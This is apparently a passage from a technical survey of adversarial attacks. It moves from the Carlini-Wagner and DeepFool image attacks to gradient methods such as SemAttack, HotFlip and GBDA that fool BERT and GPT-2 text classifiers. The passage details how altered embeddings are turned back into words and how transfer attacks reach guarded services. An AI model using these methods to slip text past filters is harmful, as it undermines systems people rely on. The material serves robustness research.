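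Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to changes in the slope of the loss during the search. Between an image and its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. The average gradient of their cross-entropy function was about a millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

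Multiplying the film classifier's logits by 10 shows the problem. The margin at "good" rises to 10, and the probability of the original label rises to almost 1. Suppose the attacker rewards a higher cross-entropy loss for that label. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has the same size as the probability of "negative", which is 0.000045 at the start and 0.5 at the boundary. Near the boundary, c = 0.08 would be enough to balance the pull of the distance term, but with that value the search stalls after moving "good" by only 0.00004. Small steps reach the boundary only if c is more than about 32. Near the boundary, the loss then outweighs the distance term about 400 to 1, so the attack does almost nothing to keep the change small. If the attacker uses the logit margin instead, the slope is constant and c = 0.04 is enough along the whole path.

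This explanation does not apply to every loss that uses probabilities. If the attacker minimises the cross-entropy of the *target* class, the slope starts close to its greatest value, and in the two-class example it only halves on the way to the boundary. That may be why the logarithm of the target's probability came within 4 per cent of the best function in the table. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the gap between the cross-entropy and log-probability rows is puzzling. The paper misprints both formulas, so the exact difference between them is unclear.

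The units are also uncertain. The paper's main results on the same digits give an average distance of 1.76, about half the figure in this comparison. If the comparison uses squared distances, that would explain most of the gap, and the 25 per cent advantage over cross-entropy would fall to roughly 12 per cent in unsquared distance.

### Keeping pixels valid

For an altered image to be valid, every pixel must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white) on the scale Carlini and Wagner use. The Basic Iterative Method clips values that leave this range. This can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because clipping moves the pixel from where the last step put it. Another option is to clip the value only inside f and let the pixel's stored value leave the range. But when that value is far above 1, small changes to it don't affect f, so f can't guide the optimiser to bring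 it back.

Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by optimising a new variable w for each pixel and calculating the pixel from it:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so w can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10, and raising w to 3 brings the pixel only to 0.998.

This change of variables is the most recognisable part of the attack, but it adds little to its strength. Using the logit margin, the attack's average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f.

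Carlini and Wagner chose Adam as the optimiser, which adjusts the step for each variable using running averages of its past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples but took much longer. On 92 per cent of runs, Adam came within 5 per cent of its final result in 1,000 steps, so most of the 10,000 steps were a precaution.

Carlini and Wagner also suggest random restarts, with starting points drawn from a ball around the original input. The ball's radius is the distance from that input to the closest adversarial example found so far.

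After the search, pixel values must be rounded to the 256 brightness levels of a stored image. Many of the attack's changes are smaller than one level, so rounding can undo them. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed. The same step is far harder for text because words are much further apart than brightness levels.

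### What it achieved on images

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each of three collections. Their attack found an adversarial example every time, for every kind of target. They counted an attack as a success however large the change was, so the distances matter more than the success rate. For ImageNet, the easiest-target column shows results for an untargeted attack, and the hardest-target column shows results for one that targets the least likely class.

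| | Random target | Easiest target | Hardest target | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 1.36 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.32 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

Changing a single grey-scale pixel from black to white is a distance of 1. If the random-target distances were spread evenly over a whole image, each pixel would change by about 16 brightness levels on MNIST, and each colour value would change by about 1.5 levels on CIFAR-10 and half a level on ImageNet. Larger images have more values to change, so each can change less.

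DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point and moves to the nearest decision boundary under that approximation. It repeats this from each new point until the label changes, usually in fewer than three rounds. DeepFool cannot aim for a particular class, so it can be compared fairly only with the Carlini-Wagner results for the easiest target class. In that comparison, the Carlini-Wagner changes were smaller by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network already mislabelled about a fifth of the images, and these need no change, which lowers the easiest-target average.

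On the film classifier, DeepFool finds the exact solution in one step. On the curved margin 1 − 6δ + 8δ², which first reaches zero at δ = 0.25, its first three points are 0.167, 0.233 and 0.249. The penalty method with c = 0.25 has its solution at the same boundary point. With only one number to change, both methods have to follow the same path. In a network with thousands of inputs, DeepFool may reach the boundary quickly but not at its closest point, and it has no step that corrects this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

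DeepFool's advantage is speed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the penalty method of Szegedy's group on four networks. On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and the penalty method took more than 4 seconds. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and the penalty method more than 50 seconds. DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly smaller on all four networks. The penalty method produced smaller perturbations than DeepFool only after Carlini and Wagner changed its loss, optimiser and search for c.

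Carlini and Wagner reported that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and about 10 times slower than the Basic Iterative Method. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. They did not give exact times because they had adapted only some of the programs to process hundreds of images at once. A full search with 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each takes 200,000 steps, whereas Kurakin and colleagues used 10 or 20 steps for their usual perturbation limits.

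Two other versions of the attack use the L0 and L∞ norms. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributed least, until the attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. The L∞ version penalises only the part of each change that exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fall below it. With random targets, the L∞ version found only slightly smaller changes than the Basic Iterative Method. Its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.16 on MNIST, compared with 0.19 for the Basic Iterative Method, and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.014. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the Basic Iterative Method found the smaller change, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

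Carlini and Wagner built these three attacks to test defensive distillation, and all three defeated it. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing any new defence with the L2 attack.

### How it compares with newer attacks

Researchers still use the attack this way. For instance, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies it to a network that analyses CT images. But the attack is no longer the best way to find a small L2 change, especially when computation is limited.

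Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, this limit covered both the search for c and the optimiser's steps, and allowed about 1/200 of the computation used in the original experiments. They scored each attack by how close its distances came to the shortest that any attack had found for the same image, with 100 as a perfect score. The table shows the L2 results for five CIFAR-10 classifiers. It gives a best and a worst score for the Carlini-Wagner attack because several software libraries implement it.

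| Classifier | Best attack | Carlini-Wagner, best code | Carlini-Wagner, worst code | DeepFool, best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.9 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 60.3 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 98.0 | 95.2 | 44.8 | 27.1 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 95.8 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 98.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 50.0 |

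Even with so few steps, the attack came within three points of the best one on the undefended network, but it fell much further behind on two of the defended networks. The implementation often mattered more than the choice of attack. One library's version computes separate gradients for the two logits in the margin, which doubles the number of backward passes and uses up the budget sooner. A researcher who reports that a classifier withstood "the Carlini-Wagner attack" should therefore name the library and the settings.

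DeepFool's score of 1.2 also shows that a success rate is of little use without a measure of distance. One version of DeepFool got the classifier that obscures its gradients to change its label for every image, but it altered the images so much that it scored 0.9.

According to Cinà and colleagues, nearly all the best attacks separate step length from gradient size. The penalty method does not, because c multiplies the gradient of f, and the right c depends on how large that gradient is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build their robustness tests from six newer L2 attacks and omit the Carlini-Wagner attack. One of the six is a version of projected gradient descent that tightens its limit ε after each success and loosens it after each failure, all within a single run, whereas Carlini and Wagner need up to 20 runs to choose c. Methods like this combine the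 two families by taking the steps of a fixed-budget attack while looking for the smallest change.

### From images to embeddings

The margin loss uses only the logits, so it and κ work unchanged for a text classifier. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply both to BERT. They perturb a text's embeddings and use Adam to minimise the perturbation's length plus c times the margin loss, in targeted and untargeted versions. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) also uses the margin loss without embeddings, to choose which characters to edit. It removes the floor at zero so that the loss can still rank sentences that already fool the classifier.

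Embeddings have no fixed range, so the tanh formula no longer serves a purpose, and SemAttack optimises the perturbation directly. The formula also would not help the attack reach the embedding of a real word, because those embeddings are separate points and confining each number to an interval does not bring the result closer to one of them.

A search for c still makes sense, because the right value depends on the input and on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling a model's embeddings and halving the weights to compensate makes the smallest successful c four times as large, since G in the formula 2m/G² has halved. SemAttack, however, uses a fixed c, chosen in preliminary trials for a high success rate and few changed words. It uses c = 100 and κ = 1 for Yelp reviews, and c = 10,000 and κ = 0 for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a classifier sorts by whether the first implies the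 second. Fixing c means the attack needs much less computation, at most 100 optimiser steps in total. But c is then no longer guaranteed to be as small as possible for each text, so the distances SemAttack finds are a poor measure of robustness.

These values are not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's either, because SemAttack's formula uses the length of the perturbation, not its square. In the film example, moving "good" by a small distance s adds s to the length term and lowers the penalty by c√5 times s. The best perturbation is therefore zero if c is below 1/√5, or about 0.447, and goes all the way to the boundary if c is above it. With the squared length, a c that is slightly too small still moves the embedding most of the way to the boundary.

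With either penalty, the smallest L2 change moves every token in proportion to its gradient, whereas a person trying to fool the classifier would rather replace only one or two words.

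## Turning altered embeddings back into words

Both attacks produce altered embeddings, but someone who wants to get a message past a spam filter can submit only text. The simplest way to turn the embeddings back into text is rounding to words, which means replacing each altered embedding with the nearest embedding of a real word, then running the classifier on the result. Carlini and Wagner had little trouble with the equivalent step for images, but with text it often restores the original sentence, and when it doesn't, the new sentence may make no sense.

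### The distance to the next word

Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a brightness level. The Carlini-Wagner changes to CIFAR-10 images came to about 1.5 levels per pixel when spread evenly, so most of the change survives. The rounding errors also go in both directions, and over thousands of values their effects on the margin largely cancel.

The gaps between words are much wider. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied a privacy technique that adds random noise to each word's embedding and then rounds to the nearest word. They proved a rule that applies to any perturbation δ. If the original word has embedding w and another word has embedding x, then w + δ stays closer to w than to x as long as

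δ · (x − w) / ‖x − w‖₂ < ½ ‖x − w‖₂

The left side measures only how far the perturbation moves towards x. Rounding therefore returns the original word unless the perturbation covers at least half the distance to another word.

A random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of any given word, just as it is to the gradient. In 300 dimensions, a random perturbation would typically have to be nearly nine times as long as the distance between two words before the altered embedding was closer to the second word than to the first. An attack's perturbation is not random, and against a sentiment classifier it probably leans towards words of the opposite sentiment, but neither attack uses the positions of words to choose the perturbation.

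Asghar and colleagues added various levels of noise to the 300-dimensional embeddings of 5,000 randomly chosen words. Rounding to the nearest word nearly always returned either the original word or one outside its 100 nearest neighbours. When they added noise to the number 400,000 and rounded to the nearest integer, they usually got a number within 100 of it unless the noise was very strong. The results differ because, in hundreds of dimensions, nearly every word is far from its nearest neighbour and only slightly farther from the next ones. Noise strong enough to leave the original word behind therefore leaves many candidates at almost the same distance. The paper compares this with shifting people's recorded locations at random and then reporting the nearest US state. A resident of Hawaii, which is isolated like most words, lands in the ocean, where the nearest state is still Hawaii, while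 the same shift takes a resident of Kansas into another state.

The distances between words depend on the embedding model. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, measured how far each of 319,000 words lies from its nearest neighbours in GloVe and fastText, two widely used sets of embeddings. The distances varied more in fastText, although the embeddings had the same number of entries, so a perturbation of a given length may change a word in one model and not in the other. Asghar and colleagues added noise with an average length of 10 to a 35-word text about a patient, using 100-dimensional GloVe embeddings. Fifteen words came back unchanged. "Oak" became "poplar", but "depression" became "evanston" and "and" became "deadlock".

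Perturbations in robustness research can be far too small to reach another word. In Zhu and colleagues' test on RoBERTa, for instance, the perturbation was limited to 1 per cent of the length of the input's embeddings. If the input has 100 tokens with embeddings of equal length, an attack that puts the whole perturbation on one token can move it by only a tenth of its embedding's length. That is enough to reach the halfway point to another word only if the two embeddings are within a fifth of an embedding's length of each other. Two embeddings of equal length that are this close have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Only near-duplicates, such as two spellings of one word, are likely to be so close.

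### Rounding "good film"

In the invented vocabulary, the three attack results from the earlier examples round as follows.

| Attack | Altered embedding | Distance to "good" | Distance to "fine" | Distance to "passable" | Label after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | (0.6, 0.3) | **0.447** | 0.608 | 0.539 | positive |
| Basic Iterative Method, ε = 0.4 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.566 | 0.806 | **0.500** | negative |
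| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.671 | 0.707 | **0.316** | negative |

Rounding turns the smallest change back into "good" and undoes the attack. The two longer perturbations become "passable" and keep the wrong label.

In general, the smallest change is the easiest to lose in rounding. Let d be its length and D the distance from the original word to a word that changes the label. To round to that word, the perturbation must move at least D/2 toward it, and it can move at most d, so D can be at most 2d. Here 2d is 0.894 and "passable" is 0.985 away, slightly too far. Any κ above about 0.1 would carry the perturbation past the halfway point. Real attacks need more than this, because in this example the direction from "good" to "passable" happens to be almost exactly the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

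A longer perturbation does not always help. If "passable" were not in the vocabulary, the attacker could move the embedding further, to (0.2, 0.1), where the margin is −1.0. The nearest word would then be "fine", which the classifier still labels positive.

Longer texts make the problem worse. If 25 words each had as much influence on the margin as "good", the smallest L2 change would be spread evenly across them and move each by only 0.447/25, or 0.018. Together, these changes would reach the boundary without moving any embedding close to another word.

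Rounding after every step does not solve this either. The first step of the Basic Iterative Method moves "good" by 0.141, and rounding moves it back to "good", so the attack repeats the same step forever. The attacker has to keep the unrounded point until the end or search over real words from the start.

### Early attempts on real text

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided rounding by choosing a real word at each step. They attacked a film-review classifier with a 10,000-word dictionary. For a word in the review, they worked out whether each entry of its embedding should rise or fall to lower the current label's score. They then replaced it with the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original in the directions that best matched those changes. In the invented vocabulary, this method would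 choose "passable" over "fine" because both entries of "passable" are lower than those of "good".

The attack changed the label of all 2,000 reviews and replaced an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06. The classifier had been trained on these same reviews, so the result covers only texts it had already seen. Before the attack, it labelled all of them correctly, but only 78 per cent of new reviews. The method ignores how far away the new word is and whether it fits the sentence. In "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", it replaced "I" with "Excellent". A reader would still take the review as negative, but would notice that something was wrong.

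Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, applied the fast gradient sign method to a classifier that reads individual characters and sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The attack changed the label of a description of a Suzuki motorcycle from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but left the text unreadable. The classifier represents each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1, so all letters are equally far apart. If the attack changes each entry by less than 0.5, the original letter's entry is still the largest, and rounding restores that letter. In the printed example, most of the words survived, but the spaces between them turned into letters such as "a", "c" and "e". That would happen if the classifier represented a space as all zeros, because the slightest change could then turn it into a letter. When Liang and colleagues altered only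 the characters with the largest gradients, the text still contained garbled words such as "purboce matorcycle".

### What rounding costs

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, measured accuracy before and after rounding. They attacked classifiers of IMDB film reviews and of Reuters news stories on two or five topics, using 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings for about 2.2 million words. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly before rounding, then after. The "gradient step" moves each entry in proportion to its gradient, not just in the direction of the gradient's sign. The number after DeepFool is the factor by which they multiplied its perturbation, which is usually 1.02.

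| Attack | IMDB | Reuters, 2 topics | Reuters, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 98.5 | 87.0 |
| Sign step, ε = 0.25 | 12.1 → 67.7 | 1.5 → 96.8 | 11.3 → 84.6 |
| Sign step, ε = 0.40 | 12.1 → 13.3 | 1.5 → 65.0 | 11.3 → 58.8 |
| Gradient step × 15 | 68.9 → 85.4 | 77.5 → 79.9 | 59.2 → 79.8 |
| Gradient step × 100 | 59.3 → 79.6 | 63.5 → 65.2 | 40.0 → 51.1 |
| DeepFool × 20 | 55.7 → 83.0 | 44.2 → 67.7 | 11.6 → 40.3 |
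| DeepFool × 50 | 54.5 → 64.2 | 44.2 → 47.2 | 11.6 → 14.0 |

Before rounding, the sign step leaves 12.1 per cent of the IMDB reviews and 1.5 per cent of the two-topic stories with the correct label. These shares equal the classifiers' error rates without an attack, as if the attack had reversed every prediction, including the mistaken ones. After rounding at ε = 0.25, accuracy on the two-topic stories is within two points of its original level, so the results before rounding greatly overstate the attack's effect on the text.

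Raising ε from 0.25 to 0.40 makes no difference before rounding, but after rounding it lowers accuracy on IMDB from 67.7 to 13.3 per cent. A sign step moves every word by the same distance, ε√300, which is 4.3 when ε is 0.25 and 6.9 when ε is 0.40. Many words therefore pass the halfway point at about the same value of ε. The gradient step moves words with large gradients much farther than the rest. On the two-topic stories, it fools fewer texts than the sign step before rounding, but rounding restores only about two points of accuracy.

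DeepFool is the closest of these methods to the Carlini-Wagner attack because it also looks for a small change. Even after Gong and colleagues made its perturbations 20 times as long, rounding restored between 23 and 29 points of accuracy. It took a factor of 50 to reduce that to about 3 points on the news stories and 10 on IMDB. (DeepFool also left more than half of the IMDB reviews correctly labelled before rounding, which is odd for a method that normally continues until the label changes. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, noticed that such attacks tend to work better in one direction, such as from positive to negative, and this may be the reason.)

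Gong and colleagues judged the quality of the new texts by Word Mover's Distance, the smallest distance that the words of one text have to move in the embedding space to reach those of the other. A short distance does not guarantee that the label still fits or that the sentence makes sense. The lowest score among their printed examples, 0.0089, belongs to a review in which the attack changed the rating "4/10" to "7/10". Numbers lie close together in the embedding space, but this edit changes the reviewer's verdict. In another review with a low score, 0.0317, the attack changed the description of a book from "sooooooo cliché" to "sooooooo TahitiNut".

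In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tested an attack, TextBugger, that misspells important words or replaces them with similar ones. Their baselines included the sign step and DeepFool, both with rounding. On film reviews and three kinds of classifier, the sign step succeeded on 25 to 41 per cent of texts and DeepFool on 24 to 35 per cent, against 80 to 95 per cent for TextBugger. Changing random words succeeded on less than 3 per cent, so the gradients remained useful after rounding. The gap between the gradient baselines and TextBugger is harder to interpret because success after rounding depends heavily on the length of the perturbation. Human readers correctly recognised 94.9 per cent of TextBugger's texts, but Li and colleagues did not compare the quality of the baselines' texts because those attacks succeeded so rarely.

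In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) made the comparison fairer by adjusting each attack until it lowered a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level before comparing the texts. The table shows results for short Yelp reviews, which the classifier labelled with 96.8 per cent accuracy before any attack. The scores are BLEU, which measures word overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 100, and they cover only the texts that fooled the classifier.

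| Attack | Accuracy lowered to about 90% | About 80% | About 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step, rounded | 34.6 | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Gradient step, rounded | 29.1 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepFool, rounded | 20.1 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| TYC, rounded one word at a time | 64.7 | 48.3 | 41.2 |

By the last column, the first three attacks have replaced almost the whole review. Xu and colleagues call the output of the two gradient methods word salad and conclude that mapping altered embeddings directly to words does not work for language.

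They ran each of these three attacks for five steps, so the sign version closely resembles the Basic Iterative Method, but they reported its results only after rounding. None of these studies ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on embeddings, and none gave figures for the Basic Iterative Method before and after rounding. The measured losses are for one-step methods and DeepFool. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 would probably lose at least as much as DeepFool without the lengthening, because its perturbations are usually shorter. This prediction is based on the geometry and on results on images.

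### Other ways back to text

Part of the damage comes from rounding every word at once. A perturbation strong enough to change the few words that affect the label also changes many others. In one of the Reuters stories that Gong and colleagues printed, the sign step replaced a fifth of the words, for example turning "June" into "July" and "It said" into "When said". Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a remedy, which is to replace words one at a time, starting with those to which the classifier is most sensitive, and to stop as soon as the label changes.

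TYC does this with the rounded words, so its BLEU scores are much higher. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu and colleagues had crowd workers judge only the three best attacks, and TYC was the only rounding attack among them. For each attack and each of two accuracy levels, the workers rated 50 texts for similarity to the original, fluency and sentiment. They found that TYC's texts preserved the content poorly and read unnaturally. Even when an attack replaces fewer words, the nearest word can still be a bad substitute. Li and colleagues point out that in some embeddings the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better".

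A language model can also choose the words. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) describes a method that passes the altered embeddings through the part of a language model that predicts missing words, so that the replacements should suit their context. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, trained a network to write a whole text from an embedding. They applied a sign step with ε = 0.05 to news stories on four topics. The attack made the classifier label 27.7 per cent of sports stories as world news, but only 2.4 per cent of world news stories as sport.

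Their network often lost the content even when the embedding was unaltered. From the embedding of a story about American cyclists winning Olympic medals, it generated one about cricket in India. Both stories were about sport, which was all their test required, but the second was not a slight alteration of the first. Generating fluent text avoids word salad, but it loses the small change that defines an adversarial example.

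### Who can use an unrounded embedding

Someone might download a public classifier and compute gradients on that copy, but still have to send ordinary text to a company that runs the same model. Li and colleagues write that commercial services usually run the model on their own servers and have users send it text through a programming interface. For these users, an altered embedding can at most suggest which words to change, and a success rate measured before rounding overstates what they can do.

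A person who can set the embeddings directly usually runs the model, and could change its output without any attack. But if a service accepted embeddings computed on the user's device, an unrounded perturbation would be a complete attack. An obvious defence would be to check that each embedding belonged to a real word.

Researchers and defenders can use altered embeddings without turning them back into words. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) alters an embedding in BERT's final layer, within L∞ limits of 0.01 to 0.3, to find out what information BERT uses when it predicts a missing word. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains classifiers on altered embeddings because generating strong adversarial text can be extremely slow.

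Distances in the embedding space can also guarantee that certain word substitutions will not change the label. In the film example, the boundary is 0.447 from "good", so replacing "good" with any word closer than that would leave the label positive. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) measures robustness to word substitutions by such distances. The Carlini-Wagner attack cannot provide this guarantee for a neural network, because it may miss a closer part of the boundary. The guarantee might also cover an antonym of "good" but not "fine", which is 0.640 away even though the classifier labels it positive too. *The King is Naked* (2021) objects to defining robustness by closeness in the embedding space for a related reason. It argues that forcing a model to treat neighbouring words alike may make it worse at handling language, and proposes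 testing models on changes that follow linguistic rules instead.

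## Using gradients to choose word substitutions

Rounding does so much damage because the attack chooses a perturbation before looking for words to match it. An attacker can instead start from the available words and use the gradient to predict how each would affect the classifier. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for this prediction.

### Scoring every swap with one gradient

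Suppose an attacker replaces a token whose embedding is a with another whose embedding is b. The input moves by b − a, so the loss changes by roughly

g · (b − a)

where g is the gradient of the loss at that position. This is the usual first-order estimate g · δ, with δ equal to the gap between two words. Ebrahimi and colleagues write it in terms of one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the chosen token. A swap moves the 1 from one place to another, and the estimate becomes the derivative for the new token minus the derivative for the old one. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses the method to generate training sentences for chatbots, gives the same formula for whole words.

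One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient at every position. For a sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, these gradients are enough to score all 600,000 possible swaps. Measuring the effects of those swaps exactly would take 600,000 runs of the classifier.

In the invented film classifier, the gradient of the margin is (2, 1). Replacing "good" with "fine" moves the embedding by (−0.5, 0.4), so the predicted change in the margin is −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6. Replacing it with "passable" moves the embedding by (−0.9, −0.4), so the predicted change is −1.8 − 0.4 = −2.2. The actual margins are 1.0 for "good", 0.4 for "fine" and −1.2 for "passable", so both predictions are exact. The margin is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the predictions are exact however far the new word is from the old one.

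HotFlip itself uses the loss, which is nonlinear even when the margin is linear. For "fine", it would predict that the loss rises by 0.16, and the true rise is 0.20. For "passable", it would predict a rise of 0.59, and the true rise is 1.15. The ranking is still right, because with two classes the loss always rises when the margin falls.

In a deep network the margin curves too, and the ranking can then be wrong. Suppose the margin is 1 − 6δ + 8δ², with one candidate word at δ = 0.3 and another at δ = 0.6. The slope at the start is −6, so the formula predicts changes of −1.8 and −3.6 and ranks the second word first. The true changes are −1.08 and −0.72, and only the first word changes the label. The score also grows with the distance to the new word, so the formula tends to rank distant words highly, although it is least reliable for them. An attacker can reduce the risk by running the classifier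 on the few top-ranked candidates before choosing one.

*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) places HotFlip among the many attacks on text that follow the fast gradient sign method. Both methods maximize the same linear approximation of the loss, but HotFlip can move only to points that correspond to real tokens.

### Several swaps, and a disappointing result for words

One swap is often not enough to change the classifier's prediction, and each swap alters the gradient for the rest of the text. HotFlip therefore calculates a new gradient after every swap, as the Basic Iterative Method does after every step. It uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each stage, extends each by one more swap and adds up the estimated gains. If the search is limited to r swaps, which is an L0 budget, it takes about b × r forward and backward passes.

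Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news stories from the AG News dataset into four topics. They kept ten texts in the beam and allowed changes to 10 per cent of the characters, including insertions and deletions, which they treated as a series of swaps. Each change also had to produce a string outside the vocabulary, so that it looked like a misprint rather than a different word. The attack succeeded on 98.2 per cent of the stories. In a report about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news (57 per cent confidence) to science and technology (95 per cent).

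The method rarely worked against a classifier that reads whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they excluded common function words. On SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They attribute this to the strict constraints. They also point out that a character-level classifier computes an embedding for any string, including misspellings, so its embeddings are packed more densely than those of a fixed vocabulary. The gap b − a can then be small, and the gradient estimate is more accurate over short distances.

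### GBDA: adjusting the probabilities of words

Although words are discrete, an attack can gradually adjust the probability of choosing each one. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in its gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA). The attack keeps a matrix Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into the probabilities of the tokens at that position.

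Every entry of Θ starts at zero except those of the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives each original token a starting probability of about 84 or 99 per cent. The attack then has to shift some of that probability to other tokens.

The attack needs a gradient to determine how to change Θ, so the classifier's input must vary smoothly with Θ. One option is to give the classifier a blend of word embeddings, weighted by the words' probabilities. If "good" and "passable" each have a probability of one half, the blend is (0.55, 0.3) and its margin is −0.1, which the film classifier labels negative. But no text has that embedding. A word drawn from these probabilities will be "good" half the time, and then the label stays positive. Blends therefore have the same problem as unrounded embeddings.

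GBDA makes the blends resemble real words by adding random noise before the softmax. For one position, with entries θ₁, θ₂, … in its row of Θ, the weights are

pⱼ = exp((θⱼ + γⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + γᵥ)/T)

Each γ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of having the largest noisy entry exactly equal to its probability. The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to that largest entry. If two tokens have noisy entries far larger than the rest, and those two entries differ by 1, the weights are 73 and 27 per cent at T = 1, and 99.995 and 0.005 per cent at T = 0.1. At low temperatures this method, called Gumbel-softmax, therefore gives the classifier nearly pure words while keeping the formula smooth enough to have a gradient.

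The attack minimises the average, over such samples, of

margin loss + λ₁ × (fluency penalty) + λ₂ × (meaning penalty)

The first term is the Carlini-Wagner margin with a required lead κ of 3, 5 or 10. The fluency penalty is the negative log-probability that a language model assigns to the text. To preserve meaning, Guo and colleagues use BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text by comparing contextual embeddings. They set λ₁ to 1 and chose λ₂ between 20 and 200 on separate data. All three terms have gradients, so Adam can adjust Θ directly, using 100 steps with ten samples per step. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, a penalty replaces a fixed limit, and the attack can change any number of words.

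Finally, the attack draws real tokens from the final probabilities. It stops at the first text the classifier mislabels, or after 100 draws. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 texts from each collection that the classifier labeled correctly before and after the attack. DBPedia consists of encyclopedia entries, and GPT-2 is a language model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier.

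| | BERT, before | BERT, after | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1 | 2.5 | 94.8 | 6.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3 | 4.7 | 97.8 | 2.9 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0 | 3.0 | 93.8 | 7.6 |
| DBPedia | 99.2 | 7.1 | 99.2 | 5.2 |

These accuracies are for real text, so rounding causes no further loss. The tokenizer could cause a small loss by splitting the text differently from the attack. For example, the attack might choose the pieces "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer may split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". About 2 per cent of tokens changed in this way, and Guo and colleagues measured all their accuracies after retokenizing the text.

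Allowing 100 draws makes the attack look more precise than it is. If only one draw in twenty fooled the classifier, the chance of at least one success in 100 would still be 99.4 per cent. The success rate of a single draw doesn't matter to an attacker who can test texts in private, but it would matter a good deal to one who has to send each attempt to a guarded service.

Repeated draws can be used to attack a classifier without using its gradients. Guo and colleagues optimised Θ against GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 of the resulting texts on a BERT classifier. The attacker needs only the predicted label from BERT for each attempt. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8 per cent after an average of 107 attempts per story.

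The fluency penalty greatly affects the quality of the text. In a story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, GBDA without the penalty changed "Brussels The European Commission" to "Uber Thecom Commission". With the penalty, it kept "Brussels" and wrote "The eurozone Union", but it also replaced Turkey with Barcelona.

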